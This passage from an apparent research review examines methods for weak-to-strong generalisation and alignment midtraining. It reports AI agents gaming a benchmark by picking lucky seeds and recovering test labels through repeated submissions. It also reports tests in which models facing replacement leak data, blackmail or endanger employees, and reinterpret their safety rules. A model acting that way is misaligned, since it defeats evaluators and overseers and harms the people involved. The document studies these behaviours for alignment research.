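Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to the text making the task more salient, but they report no measure of salience before and after the generative step. Probes like those they used on the language benchmarks could have shown whether preferences and reply length became easier to read from the student's activations. A gain for preferences alone, or a much larger gain for preferences than for reply length, would support their explanation.

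The alternative explanation that the student learned everything faster doesn't fit the results very well. Large students on this task were often already getting worse by the end of the epoch, so speeding up all learning equally would have started the decline earlier and lowered their final PGR. Faster learning could explain some of the improvement in students close in size to their supervisors, because their accuracy was usually still rising.

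A more serious alternative explanation is that the training helped the student adapt to the chat format. Base models learn mainly from ordinary documents, so transcripts between a user and an assistant may be somewhat unfamiliar to them. Any chat text might have helped, not just text from the comparison data. Testing this would require training a second student on the same amount of unrelated chat text, and Burns and colleagues report no such control.

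Gururangan and colleagues ran controls of this kind, though with correct labels. The table gives their F1 scores for the four tasks from scientific papers. For the last column, they used Amazon reviews with the two biomedical tasks and news articles with the two computer science tasks.

| Task | No extra text | Task's own text | Text from another task in the field | Large collection from the field | Large collection from another field |
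|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Reasons for citing a paper | 63.0 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 77.3 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

On the biomedical tasks, only relevant text helped. Amazon reviews lowered the scores on both tasks, as did text from the other biomedical task. This is what one would expect if the text has to make a particular concept more prominent. But on the computer science tasks, news articles provided most of the benefit of the task's own text, 3.4 of 4.4 points on one and 1.9 of 2.0 on the other. A researcher who had tried only the task's own text would not have known that news articles could provide most of the gain. The collection of news articles was far larger, so the comparison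 isn't quite fair, and scores on the citation task varied a lot between runs.

Training on text from an unrelated field lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, left one unchanged and raised two. So extra training on just any text is unlikely to explain Burns and colleagues' result. Adaptation to chat could still explain it, because chat transcripts from another source would be related text, closer to the text in the fourth column than to that in the last.

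The two explanations also overlap. A model can pick up the length of a reply in almost any format, but to judge its quality, it has to keep track of what the user asked and which words belong to the assistant. Familiarity with the transcript format could therefore make quality easier to use while doing little for length. Quality would become more salient relative to length, as Burns and colleagues suppose, but the text would not have to come from the task itself. A developer could use any large collection of conversations.

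Burns and colleagues report the effect of generative fine-tuning only on ChatGPT comparison data, so it is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond the conversations that supplied the text. Gururangan and colleagues found that adapting a model to one task could make it worse at another in the same field. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines weak-to-strong reward models under preference shift, where evaluation preferences differ from training preferences.

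### Information in the replies themselves

The generative step uses no preference labels, but the replies may still carry information about quality, because some of them could have come from people or from models stronger than the student. Burns and colleagues raise this problem and compare it with what they call pretraining leakage, where a student may find a task artificially easy because its pretraining data already contained examples of people doing it well.

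The main defence is that the training text includes the replies that people ranked worst, so in principle it shouldn't reveal which replies people preferred. This rules out the most direct kind of leakage, but not all kinds. Suppose a strong model wrote 70% of the replies, a weak model wrote the other 30%, and people nearly always preferred the strong model's reply. A student trained on all the replies would tend to assign higher probability to the strong model's style because it is more common. Those probabilities would then roughly predict people's preferences, even though the student had never seen a preference label.

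With equal numbers of replies from each model, the student would have no reason to favour either style, but it could still learn to distinguish them. The weak labels would then only have to indicate which style is better. This resembles the sentiment neuron, except that the text has made authorship prominent instead of sentiment. On the comparison data, knowing which model wrote a reply might be almost as useful as knowing the reply's quality, but it would be much less useful for comparing two replies by the same model.

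Leakage could raise PGR even when the ceiling model goes through the same extra step. The ceiling model is trained on correct preferences, so it already has good information about quality and gains less from hints in the text than a student trained on weak labels does.

Burns and colleagues reply that reward modelling remains far from trivial even in this set-up, and the results support this, since most of the gap remained after the generative step. But the results don't show how much of the improvement came from leakage. They leave for future work the option of collecting replies only from weaker models. That would be a good test, particularly because a developer supervising the most capable model available could use that model's own replies but would have none from a better one.

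*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trains a strong model on replies from weak models, but it does not test whether unlabelled text is enough. The method compares a weak model before and after alignment training and generates replies that the aligned version favours more strongly. The strong model trains first on these replies, then on pairs of better and worse ones. Because the choice of replies reflects the weak model's preferences, the first stage is another form of weak supervision. A fair test of unlabelled text would also have to include the weak model's bad replies.

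### Little independent evidence

No independent replication of the generative step on open models seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The most relevant study on open models, by EleutherAI, covered language benchmarks but not reward modelling. EleutherAI tried different loss functions, filtering out doubtful labels and relabelling the data with probes, mostly without success. It did not try generative fine-tuning. To explain these results, EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these benchmarks. If so, generative fine-tuning would add little on them, and chat preferences would be a more informative test.

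*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports results for generative fine-tuning, but they can't be used as a replication. Its gains, 10 to 20% from the generative step and a PGR of 30 to 40% with early stopping, are the same as in the 2023 paper. It describes replacing the output layer of GPT-4-family models through OpenAI's API, which doesn't give outside users that access. Its methods section lists two kinds of task, language benchmarks and chess, but its results add a third, ChatGPT reward modelling, for which OpenAI's data is proprietary.

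Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's ablation, which removes one component at a time, doesn't support their conclusion either. Of the three versions they list, the one without generative fine-tuning scores highest, with an accuracy of 0.85 and a PGR of 0.70. Without bootstrapping, which trains a series of intermediate models, accuracy is 0.80 and PGR is 0.55. If anything, generative fine-tuning looks like the least important component, yet they describe it as one of the two most important. They also give no score for the complete method, so readers can't tell whether removing any component did harm.

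The evidence that unlabelled text helps a student trained on weak labels therefore comes almost entirely from one group's experiments on private models and data. Repeating them should not be very expensive, since open models as small as those Wen and colleagues used would be enough to compare text from the task with other conversations and with replies written only by the supervisor. Each comparison would need several runs, because when Dubey reanalysed one set of results using a single random sample per task, nearly half of the reanalyses found a clear effect where the full data showed none.

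## The view that the concept should be named in the prompt

Further training on unlabelled text doesn't let the developer choose which features become more prominent. A developer who can describe the intended concept, or give a few examples of it, could put the description or examples in the student's prompt instead. This takes little compute and is easy to undo, because a prompt doesn't change the student's weights.

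Developers can use such a prompt instead of training the student, use it to have the student correct the weak labels before training on them, or keep it in the input during fine-tuning.

### How a prompt selects a task

The usual explanation is Bayesian. Pretraining text in effect covers many tasks, and a model predicts the next word better if it can infer the task from the preceding text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the context as updating the model's beliefs about the task while its weights stay fixed. The model learns how to make this inference during pretraining and only applies it when prompted.

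*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes between using the context to select the right task and performing well on tasks that were absent from pretraining. Naming a concept should help mainly with selection. Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal representation of the selected task can be reused. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), researchers took the representation that a model formed while reading one prompt and inserted it while the model read a different prompt that contained no instructions or examples. The model then did the original task.

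Suppose a student's prompt contains five pairs of replies with weak labels. The supervisor picked the better reply in three pairs and the longer reply in all five. If the labels track quality but are right only 60% of the time, the probability of these exact labels is 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.035. If the labels track length, the probability is 1. The examples therefore multiply the odds in favour of length by about 29.

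If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of quality, perhaps because an instruction mentions it, they fall to about 35 to 1 after five examples. After ten examples in the same proportions, they are nearly even. After thousands, the instruction makes no difference. Fine-tuning is not Bayesian inference, and real models follow this arithmetic only roughly, but the arithmetic suggests that naming a concept matters most when there are few weak labels.

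### Prompting instead of training

Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven of their language benchmarks, four with questions and answers and three about moral judgement. In the prompt for science questions, they introduced a question and an answer, then named the intended concept directly with the instruction "Respond with 1 if the answer is correct, and with 0 otherwise." For few-shot prompting, they added five labelled examples.

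Accuracy was lower when the five labels came from a weak supervisor than when they were correct, though the drop was smaller with stronger supervisors. The instruction therefore didn't fully prevent the supervisor's mistakes from affecting the student.

Small students did worse when prompted with five weak labels than when fine-tuned on weak labels, but the largest did about as well or better when prompted. Fine-tuning with the loss term that rewards confidence still generally beat prompting.

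On chess puzzles, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size that had no fine-tuning and was prompted with only the moves leading up to the position. Training on weak labels can therefore hide an ability that a plain prompt would bring out.

These results may overstate the benefit of prompting, because Burns and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, naming a concept would help less when people have rarely written about it or have never done the task well.

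*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* found that the wording used to name the concept also matters. Each prompt contained 16 correctly labelled examples, but two features fitted the labels. One was the feature the dataset was built to test, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was an alternative such as length or genre. The researchers then tried to make GPT-3 use one feature or the other. They compared the base model with a version trained to follow instructions.

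The top row of the table gives the share of test cases in which the model used the intended feature without help. The other rows give the change in percentage points. The columns for the dataset's own feature leave out sentiment, which both models already strongly favoured.

| Change to the prompt | Dataset's feature, base model | Dataset's feature, instruction-tuned | Alternative feature, base model | Alternative feature, instruction-tuned |
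|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation after each example | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples fit only the intended feature | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

For the instruction-tuned model, an instruction worked slightly better than replacing half of the examples with ones that ruled out the rival feature. Instructions did almost nothing for the base model, but replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words such as "short" and "long" helped a lot.

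This matters because the students in weak-to-strong experiments are usually base models. Burns and colleagues named the concept in an instruction but used 1 and 0 as the answers, which was the least effective combination for base GPT-3. Words such as "correct" and "incorrect" might have worked better, although much larger base models may respond better to instructions than GPT-3 did.

### Rewriting the weak labels

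A developer can also use prompts to improve the labels before training. In label refinement, the strong model reads several weakly labelled examples and then answers a new question, or it reads a question with its weak answer and corrects that answer. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the new answers. The developer hopes the strong model can infer from the examples what the supervisor was trying to do, and do it better.

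Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proved that this leaves an error that more data can't remove. In their theory, a strong model answers a question *x* by settling on a concept *k* and then answering according to it. The refined answers *y* have the distribution

*q*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) is how the strong model answers when it uses concept *k*, and *w*ₖ(*x*) is how often it settles on *k* after reading the weak labels. The theory assumes that its answers are good once it has the right concept, so the errors come from the choice of concept.

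If the strong model identifies the intended concept from the weak examples 90% of the time, one refined label in ten follows a different concept. Collecting more weak labels doesn't reduce this error if each prompt still contains the same number of them.

When the strong model corrects one weak label at a time, the weight on a wrong concept *k* is at most of the order of

*p*(*k* | *x*) · exp(−*c*Δₖ²)

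Here *p*(*k* | *x*) is the weight the strong model gave to *k* before it was given the weak label, and *c* is a constant. Δₖ is the difference between the supervisor's typical label and the label the strong model would predict from a weak source that used *k*. Refinement therefore works well when the strong model initially gave the wrong concepts little weight, or when those concepts would have produced clearly different labels. It works badly when the supervisor's biases make its labels look as if they came from another concept. An instruction naming the intended concept might help by lowering *p*(*k* | *x*) for the other concepts.

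Somerstep and colleagues also proved that training directly on the weak labels leaves a permanent error. They describe another procedure that converges on the right answers. It identifies the concepts behind the strong and weak models' outputs separately and then matches them, but they say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

In a test of all three methods, GPT-4o-mini was taught a persona from answers written by smaller models. Training directly on those answers made it less accurate. Refined answers preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, because refinement also kept some of the behaviour that training was supposed to change. The matching procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona.

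In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues went further in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and had base models produce all of their own labels. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the model's zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy with correct labels. This measure differs from PGR, where the gap starts from a weak supervisor's accuracy.

Adding examples with *random* labels to the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap to prompting with many correctly labelled examples. When Llama 3.1 70B compared chat replies, a single randomly labelled example brought it within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. A random label contains no information about quality, so the example probably helped by showing the model what kind of judgement to make and how to format its answer. The concept was already in the prompt, since each item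 was a claim that one reply was better than the other.

This worked better on some tasks than others. On school mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with correct ones. When the model had to guess the gender of a blog's author, random labels made it significantly less accurate than having no examples.

Shrivastava and colleagues' best simple method repeats the labelling:

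1. The model labels some examples without any help.
2. It labels more examples with eight of those predictions in its prompt.
3. The new labels go into prompts with 32 examples, and the model labels the data for fine-tuning.

They also made the labels logically consistent at each step. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if they give different numbers. The method closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. The TruthfulQA result overstates how well the method works, because the consistency rule for that dataset used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together.

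The results also depended on having little training data. When the researchers increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points. In most cases the methods without correct labels gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs taught the model something new, which the model's own labels can't do.

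Their datasets also contained no common feature more salient than the truth, whereas the worry about weak labels is that the data will contain one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods against three more realistic difficulties, and no method performed reliably well on all three.

### Keeping the prompt during fine-tuning

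The most direct way to combine a prompt with weak labels is to put the prompt before every training example. The model then starts fine-tuning with the task already in its context, so it may need to learn less from the labels.

Mallen and Belrose (2024) tried this in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, while studying how to spend a labelling budget. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. They trained Llama 3 8B first on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on any correct ones. In one version, every input began with two other weakly labelled examples. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three question-answering datasets.

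| Budget | Share of labels that are weak | No prompt | Two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

The prompt's largest gain, 5 points, came when training used only weak labels, about 650 in total. Few-shot prompting without fine-tuning reached 58%, so combining prompting with fine-tuning clearly beat either method alone. The standard deviation between runs was about 2 points in most cases, which makes the 5-point gain fairly convincing and the smaller ones much less so. A higher ceiling explains little of the 5-point gain, because the prompt added only 1 point when the entire largest budget was spent on correct labels.

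Mallen and Belrose suggest that the prompt makes the task more salient in the model's activations, but the accuracy figures are also consistent with faster learning. In the two-feature model, doubling the scales of both the concept and the error doesn't favour the concept, but it helps a student that hasn't trained for long. A student with only 650 labels may well be at that stage, and the gain disappeared at the next budget. But a tenth of the labels at that budget were correct, which confounds the comparison. A better test would keep adding weak labels and check whether the prompted student stays ahead.

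The quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal, and that of the two examples in the prompt hardly at all. The small effect of the prompt examples fits the results with random labels better than Burns and colleagues' finding that weak labels in a prompt lower accuracy. One possible reason is that fine-tuning overrides whatever the model inferred from wrong labels in the prompt.

The result supports naming the concept only indirectly, because the prompt demonstrated the task with examples labelled 0 and 1, without an instruction or meaningful label words. Given the GPT-3 results, adding meaningful label words would be a natural next experiment. Researchers also keep prompts in the input during fine-tuning for the opposite purpose, to prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait.

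### The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

The current reference point for weak-to-strong methods is the group of methods that AI agents found in the study by Wen and colleagues, which reached a PGR of up to 0.97 on chat preferences. The researchers had tuned four methods themselves, and these reached at most 0.23: training on all the weak labels, on only the confident ones, or on labels derived from the student's zero-shot judgements, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

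The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different starting direction. They shared findings and code, worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Their methods included these five:

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Finds a direction in the student's activations that reverses when the two replies swap places, gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it, then rewards confident answers that also reverse | 0.93 |
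| EM Posterior | Combines the student's prompted judgements with the weak labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Trains on the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
| MDL Curriculum | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples on which the student's loss falls least during training | 0.62 |

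These scores are probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their PGR each time, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test set. Some agents picked lucky random seeds, and some recovered test labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such hacks. The agents' best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents had not used to develop it, so overfitting to one test set does not fully explain its success.

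EM Posterior makes the most direct use of prompts. It asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records the difference between the log-probabilities of answering A and B. Putting the replies in both orders helps to cancel any general tendency to answer A. The method then estimates how reliable each weak label is from the supervisor's confidence, the average of these differences, how much they vary, and whether they agree with the label. Finally, it applies Bayes' rule:

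P(A is better | evidence) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better | prompted answers)

For example, suppose the prompted answers give an 80% chance that A is better, but the supervisor chose B. Suppose also that on pairs like this, the supervisor chooses B 65% of the time when B is better and 35% of the time when A is better. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for A and 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 for B, so the chance that A is better is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.13), or about 68%. The student trains on this probability instead of the supervisor's label. The method then re-estimates the supervisor's reliability using the trained student's predictions, updates the labels and trains again, for two rounds in all.

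The prompts here measure how much the student already uses reply quality, and the method writes that information into the labels. They don't make reply quality more salient to the student. The other methods that rely on the student's own judgements or representations have much the same limitation. They work well when the concept is already salient but help little when it isn't.

In the production test on Claude Sonnet 4, Wen and colleagues used EM Posterior. It gained only 0.5 points, within the noise, because the differences between the prompted answers were too small to correct many labels. In the example above, if the prompted answers had given A a 52% chance instead of 80%, A's final probability would have been 37%, and the supervisor's choice of B would have stood. Anthropic describes EM Posterior as the agents' most effective method, but another method scored higher, so the production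 test doesn't show how the best one would have done.

Another of the agents' methods failed in a similar way. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions and reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics, but made results worse on coding, where those predictions were much less accurate.

Wen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4 could have given a stronger signal in the production test with better prompts. They asked only for a one-letter answer, A or B. They didn't let the model reason before answering, or compare the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations. A developer can measure the prompted signal without labels, but a weak signal could mean either that the student doesn't represent the concept well or that the prompt failed to bring it out, as happened with Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions.

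## The view that the concept should be explained in documents beforehand

A prompt can name a concept in a sentence or two, but this helps only if the student already connects those words with the right judgement. A developer who doubts this can use midtraining, in which the student trains on thousands of documents about what the concept requires and why before it trains on examples of the task. Midtraining uses the same next-token prediction as generative fine-tuning, but someone has to decide what the documents should contain.

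*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model spec, a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Developers usually teach a spec through demonstrations, conversations in which the assistant behaves as intended. Li and colleagues argue that several rules fit the same demonstrations, and a model that learns the wrong one may behave well in situations like the training examples and badly elsewhere. If the model has already trained on documents that state the intended rule and the reasons for it, the demonstrations should lead it to follow that rule rather than another.

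A student choosing between reply quality and reply length has a similar problem. But unlike weak labels, the demonstrations here are correct, though ambiguous.

### Writing the documents

The new stage normally comes after pretraining and before any chat training or demonstrations. Li and colleagues followed this order in their small experiments, but their tests of harmful behaviour used models that had already been through chat training.

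Language models write the documents. The usual method, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, describe it, is to split one statement of the rule into separate facts or values and generate many varied documents that each reinforce a few of them. Their own procedure, for an invented rulebook, had four steps:

1. They crossed 36 workplace settings with 68 document types, such as incident reports and meeting minutes, and assigned each document one part of the rulebook.
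2. A planning model chose titles and audiences without access to the rules.
3. Another model wrote each document, criticised it and rewrote it from scratch.
4. A judge model rejected documents that misstated the rule, missed the assigned part, reasoned wrongly, added new criteria or sounded unnatural.

About a fifth of the documents failed these or simpler automatic checks.

Poor documents can do harm. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. For weeks, the team got no positive results and often saw severe losses of capability. The team suspects that if every document describes a situation that calls for a certain trait, the model learns to show the trait all the time. The source document that worked best also covered when a trait should give way, and midtraining then improved results on most but not all of the team's alignment tests. In weak-to-strong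 training, documents about reply quality that kept praising thoroughness could similarly make length more prominent.

### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues wrote two specs for Llama 3.1 8B that gave the same cheese preferences but different reasons for them. One spec said the preferred cheeses were affordable and accessible, and the other said they were American. They trained a separate copy of the base model on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

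The transcripts fit both reasons, so any difference between the copies had to come from the documents. Li and colleagues looked for differences in areas unrelated to cheese. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy with the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs.

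The released *Model Spec Midtraining* documents explain the concept directly. The pro-America set contains 6,400 documents written as product reviews, podcast transcripts, audit reports and similar texts. They present Llama as an assistant that judges a cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry, and 1,400 of them come under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". Training on these documents alone could make a model more pro-American.

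If the documents alone had produced the generalisation, the experiment would have shown only that a model can absorb a value from text about it. Li and colleagues therefore included a documents-only condition, training models on the documents and then on general chat data without any cheese preferences. These models generalised less well than those also trained on the cheese transcripts.

A stricter test also subtracts what the transcripts do without the documents. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

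interaction = both − documents only − transcripts only + neither

where each term is how often the model expresses the value. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the transcripts, beyond their direct effect. The table gives the interaction in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
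|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0* |
| Gemma | +11.5* | +4.3* |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2* |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9* | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4* | +6.2* |

Llama, the model in the original experiment, shows a clear interaction for America and none for affordability. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese transcripts than with them. Baines and colleagues did only one training run per condition and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that the documents produce much of their effect directly, without the transcripts.

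A direct effect could still be useful to a developer with weak labels, but it would raise PGR even if the student learned nothing more from its supervisor.

### Harmful behaviour in agents

Li and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions a model takes while working as an agent. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The demonstrations were short conversations, quite unlike the test.

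The comparison method used only demonstrations, in which the assistant reasoned step by step before answering. It follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for training models to reason about their rules. The table gives the rate of harmful behaviour. The "re-tested" columns are from Baines and colleagues, who reran the released models.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, re-tested | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, re-tested |
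|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The result for Qwen2.5 is impressive, and it held up when Baines and colleagues retrained the models (6% with the documents, 44% without). On Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, and adding the documents lowered the rate by only about 3 points in the re-test.

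The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations for a comparable result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and a tenth with it. With the largest numbers of demonstrations, though, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3, and both rates were close to zero. Li and colleagues infer that midtraining may add little to very large amounts of reasoning training, although a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

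This saving may be the most relevant result for weak labels, because if a developer could stop after a fortieth of the labels, the student would have much less time to learn its supervisor's errors. But an experiment with correct demonstrations can't show whether the documents speed up learning of the concept more than learning of the errors.

### Rules and reasons

Must the documents give reasons, or would a clear set of rules do? Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the values behind them, and the last added more detailed subrules, at the same length as the version with values. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons did better than subrules against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

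| | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

So reasons help, but more detail helps too. It would be a stretch to conclude from this that rules can't generalise.

In the Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from reasons, though in demonstrations rather than documents. They generated scenarios in which the assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not use them. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its rate of harmful behaviour in similar tests from 22% to only 15%. They then generated transcripts with extra instructions that made the assistant reason more openly about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to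 about 3%. The assistant behaved ethically in both sets of transcripts, so the difference in results came from how it explained itself.

They also trained on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the improved scenario transcripts. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When Claude didn't rewrite each answer at the end to fit its constitution (Anthropic's equivalent of a model spec), the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

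Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably. The models then had only a small amount of general chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories were specifically about blackmail. Models learned the facts of the constitution less well from documents that had been turned into questions and answers.

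Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But recall was not enough for the Google DeepMind team's early models, which could list the intended traits after midtraining without reliably showing them in conversation. Linear probes are limited as a measure of salience for the same reason, since a model can represent a concept without using it.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 2,500 documents that described concern for animals as something competent institutions and helpful AI systems naturally have, and that associated it with good results. The documents made no moral argument. The trained model scored 76.8% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40.4% for a copy trained on a similar number of questions and answers in favour of animals.

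The comparison is uneven because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from only 0.19 million. The advantage was also gone after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated chat. But the result suggests that repeatedly associating a value with the assistant can have a large effect, at least for a while, even if nobody explains why the value is right.

### From ambiguous demonstrations to wrong labels

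The two-feature model shows why these results may not carry over to weak labels. In the cheese transcripts, the two candidate reasons always agree. Call their shared value *x*, so that *c* = *e* = *x*, and let the label be *x* as well. The student now predicts (*au* + *bv*)*x*. Gradient descent changes *u* in proportion to *a* and *v* in proportion to *b*. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio *a* to *b* until *au* + *bv* = 1, when the prediction matches the label. The intended concept then accounts for this share of the prediction:

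*a*²/(*a*² + *b*²)

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the share is 80%. More training doesn't change it, because no error remains to correct.

Raising a concept's prominence settles the outcome permanently when the examples are ambiguous, but with weak labels it gives the concept only an initial advantage. Baines and colleagues found that even a small share of conflicting examples can undo the effect of midtraining.

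No published study seems to have tested midtraining followed by training on weak labels. The closest is probably *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), in which O'Brien, Young and colleagues used deliberately harmful data. They fine-tuned a base model with 120 billion parameters on about 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gave dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. In some versions, the assistant also had a harmless habit, such as answering in German.

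Before fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave unsafely only in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. They put this token in the system prompt during fine-tuning and left it out during testing. The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model trained on the documents still learned to answer in German.

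Documents can therefore change which properties of flawed data a model carries over to other situations. But another method, which used far fewer resources, was to fine-tune with a prompt that described the assistant as one that deliberately gives harmful advice. This did better than the documents on dangerous advice and about as well on the broader tests. Both methods also relied on knowing what was wrong with the data, which a developer with weak labels may not know.

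### Raising a concept or teaching one

Midtraining may make a concept the model already has relevant to new examples, rather than raise the concept's salience. Llama presumably represented affordability and America well before Li and colleagues trained it, but there was no reason for it to connect either with its own cheese preferences. The documents may have taught it that connection without strengthening either concept.

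Midtraining can also teach a concept from scratch. Baines and colleagues invented a rulebook, a charter for assigning crews to trading ships, so the model could not have learned it in pretraining. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter and then on demonstrations that fitted both the charter and a policy of maximising profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

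Other results look more like an increase in the salience of a concept the model already had. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. Both copies then received the same reasoning training. The first copy did better on questions close to the documents. On most of the broader chat tests, the two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy trained without the documents. The paper suggests that "increased saliency" of alignment as a topic could explain this. On agentic tests, however, neither set of documents made a significant difference on average.

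O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced their documents with ones about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking. Misbehaviour still fell, though less than with documents about unsafe behaviour. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that their documents about animals increased a model's compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. Documents about urban density did not increase it as much, so the effect probably depended on a broader idea of compassion that the model already had.

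The distinction matters to a developer with weak labels because whoever teaches a concept must understand it well enough to explain it correctly. If the weak supervisor writes the documents, the student could learn its mistakes from the documents as well as from the labels.

Three measurements would help to tell whether the documents raise the salience of a concept the model already has or teach it a new one. The first is to check, before midtraining, whether a probe or a few correct examples already elicit the concept. If neither does, the documents probably have to teach it. The second is to train a copy of the model on documents that discuss the same subject but endorse the opposite rule. If the copy improves by a similar amount, attention to the subject matters more than the explanation. The third is to midtrain the ceiling model too. With plenty of correct labels, a model that already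 has the concept should find it without help, so documents that only raise its salience should improve the student much more than the ceiling model, while documents that teach something new should improve both.

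## The view that the concept should be amplified in the model's activations

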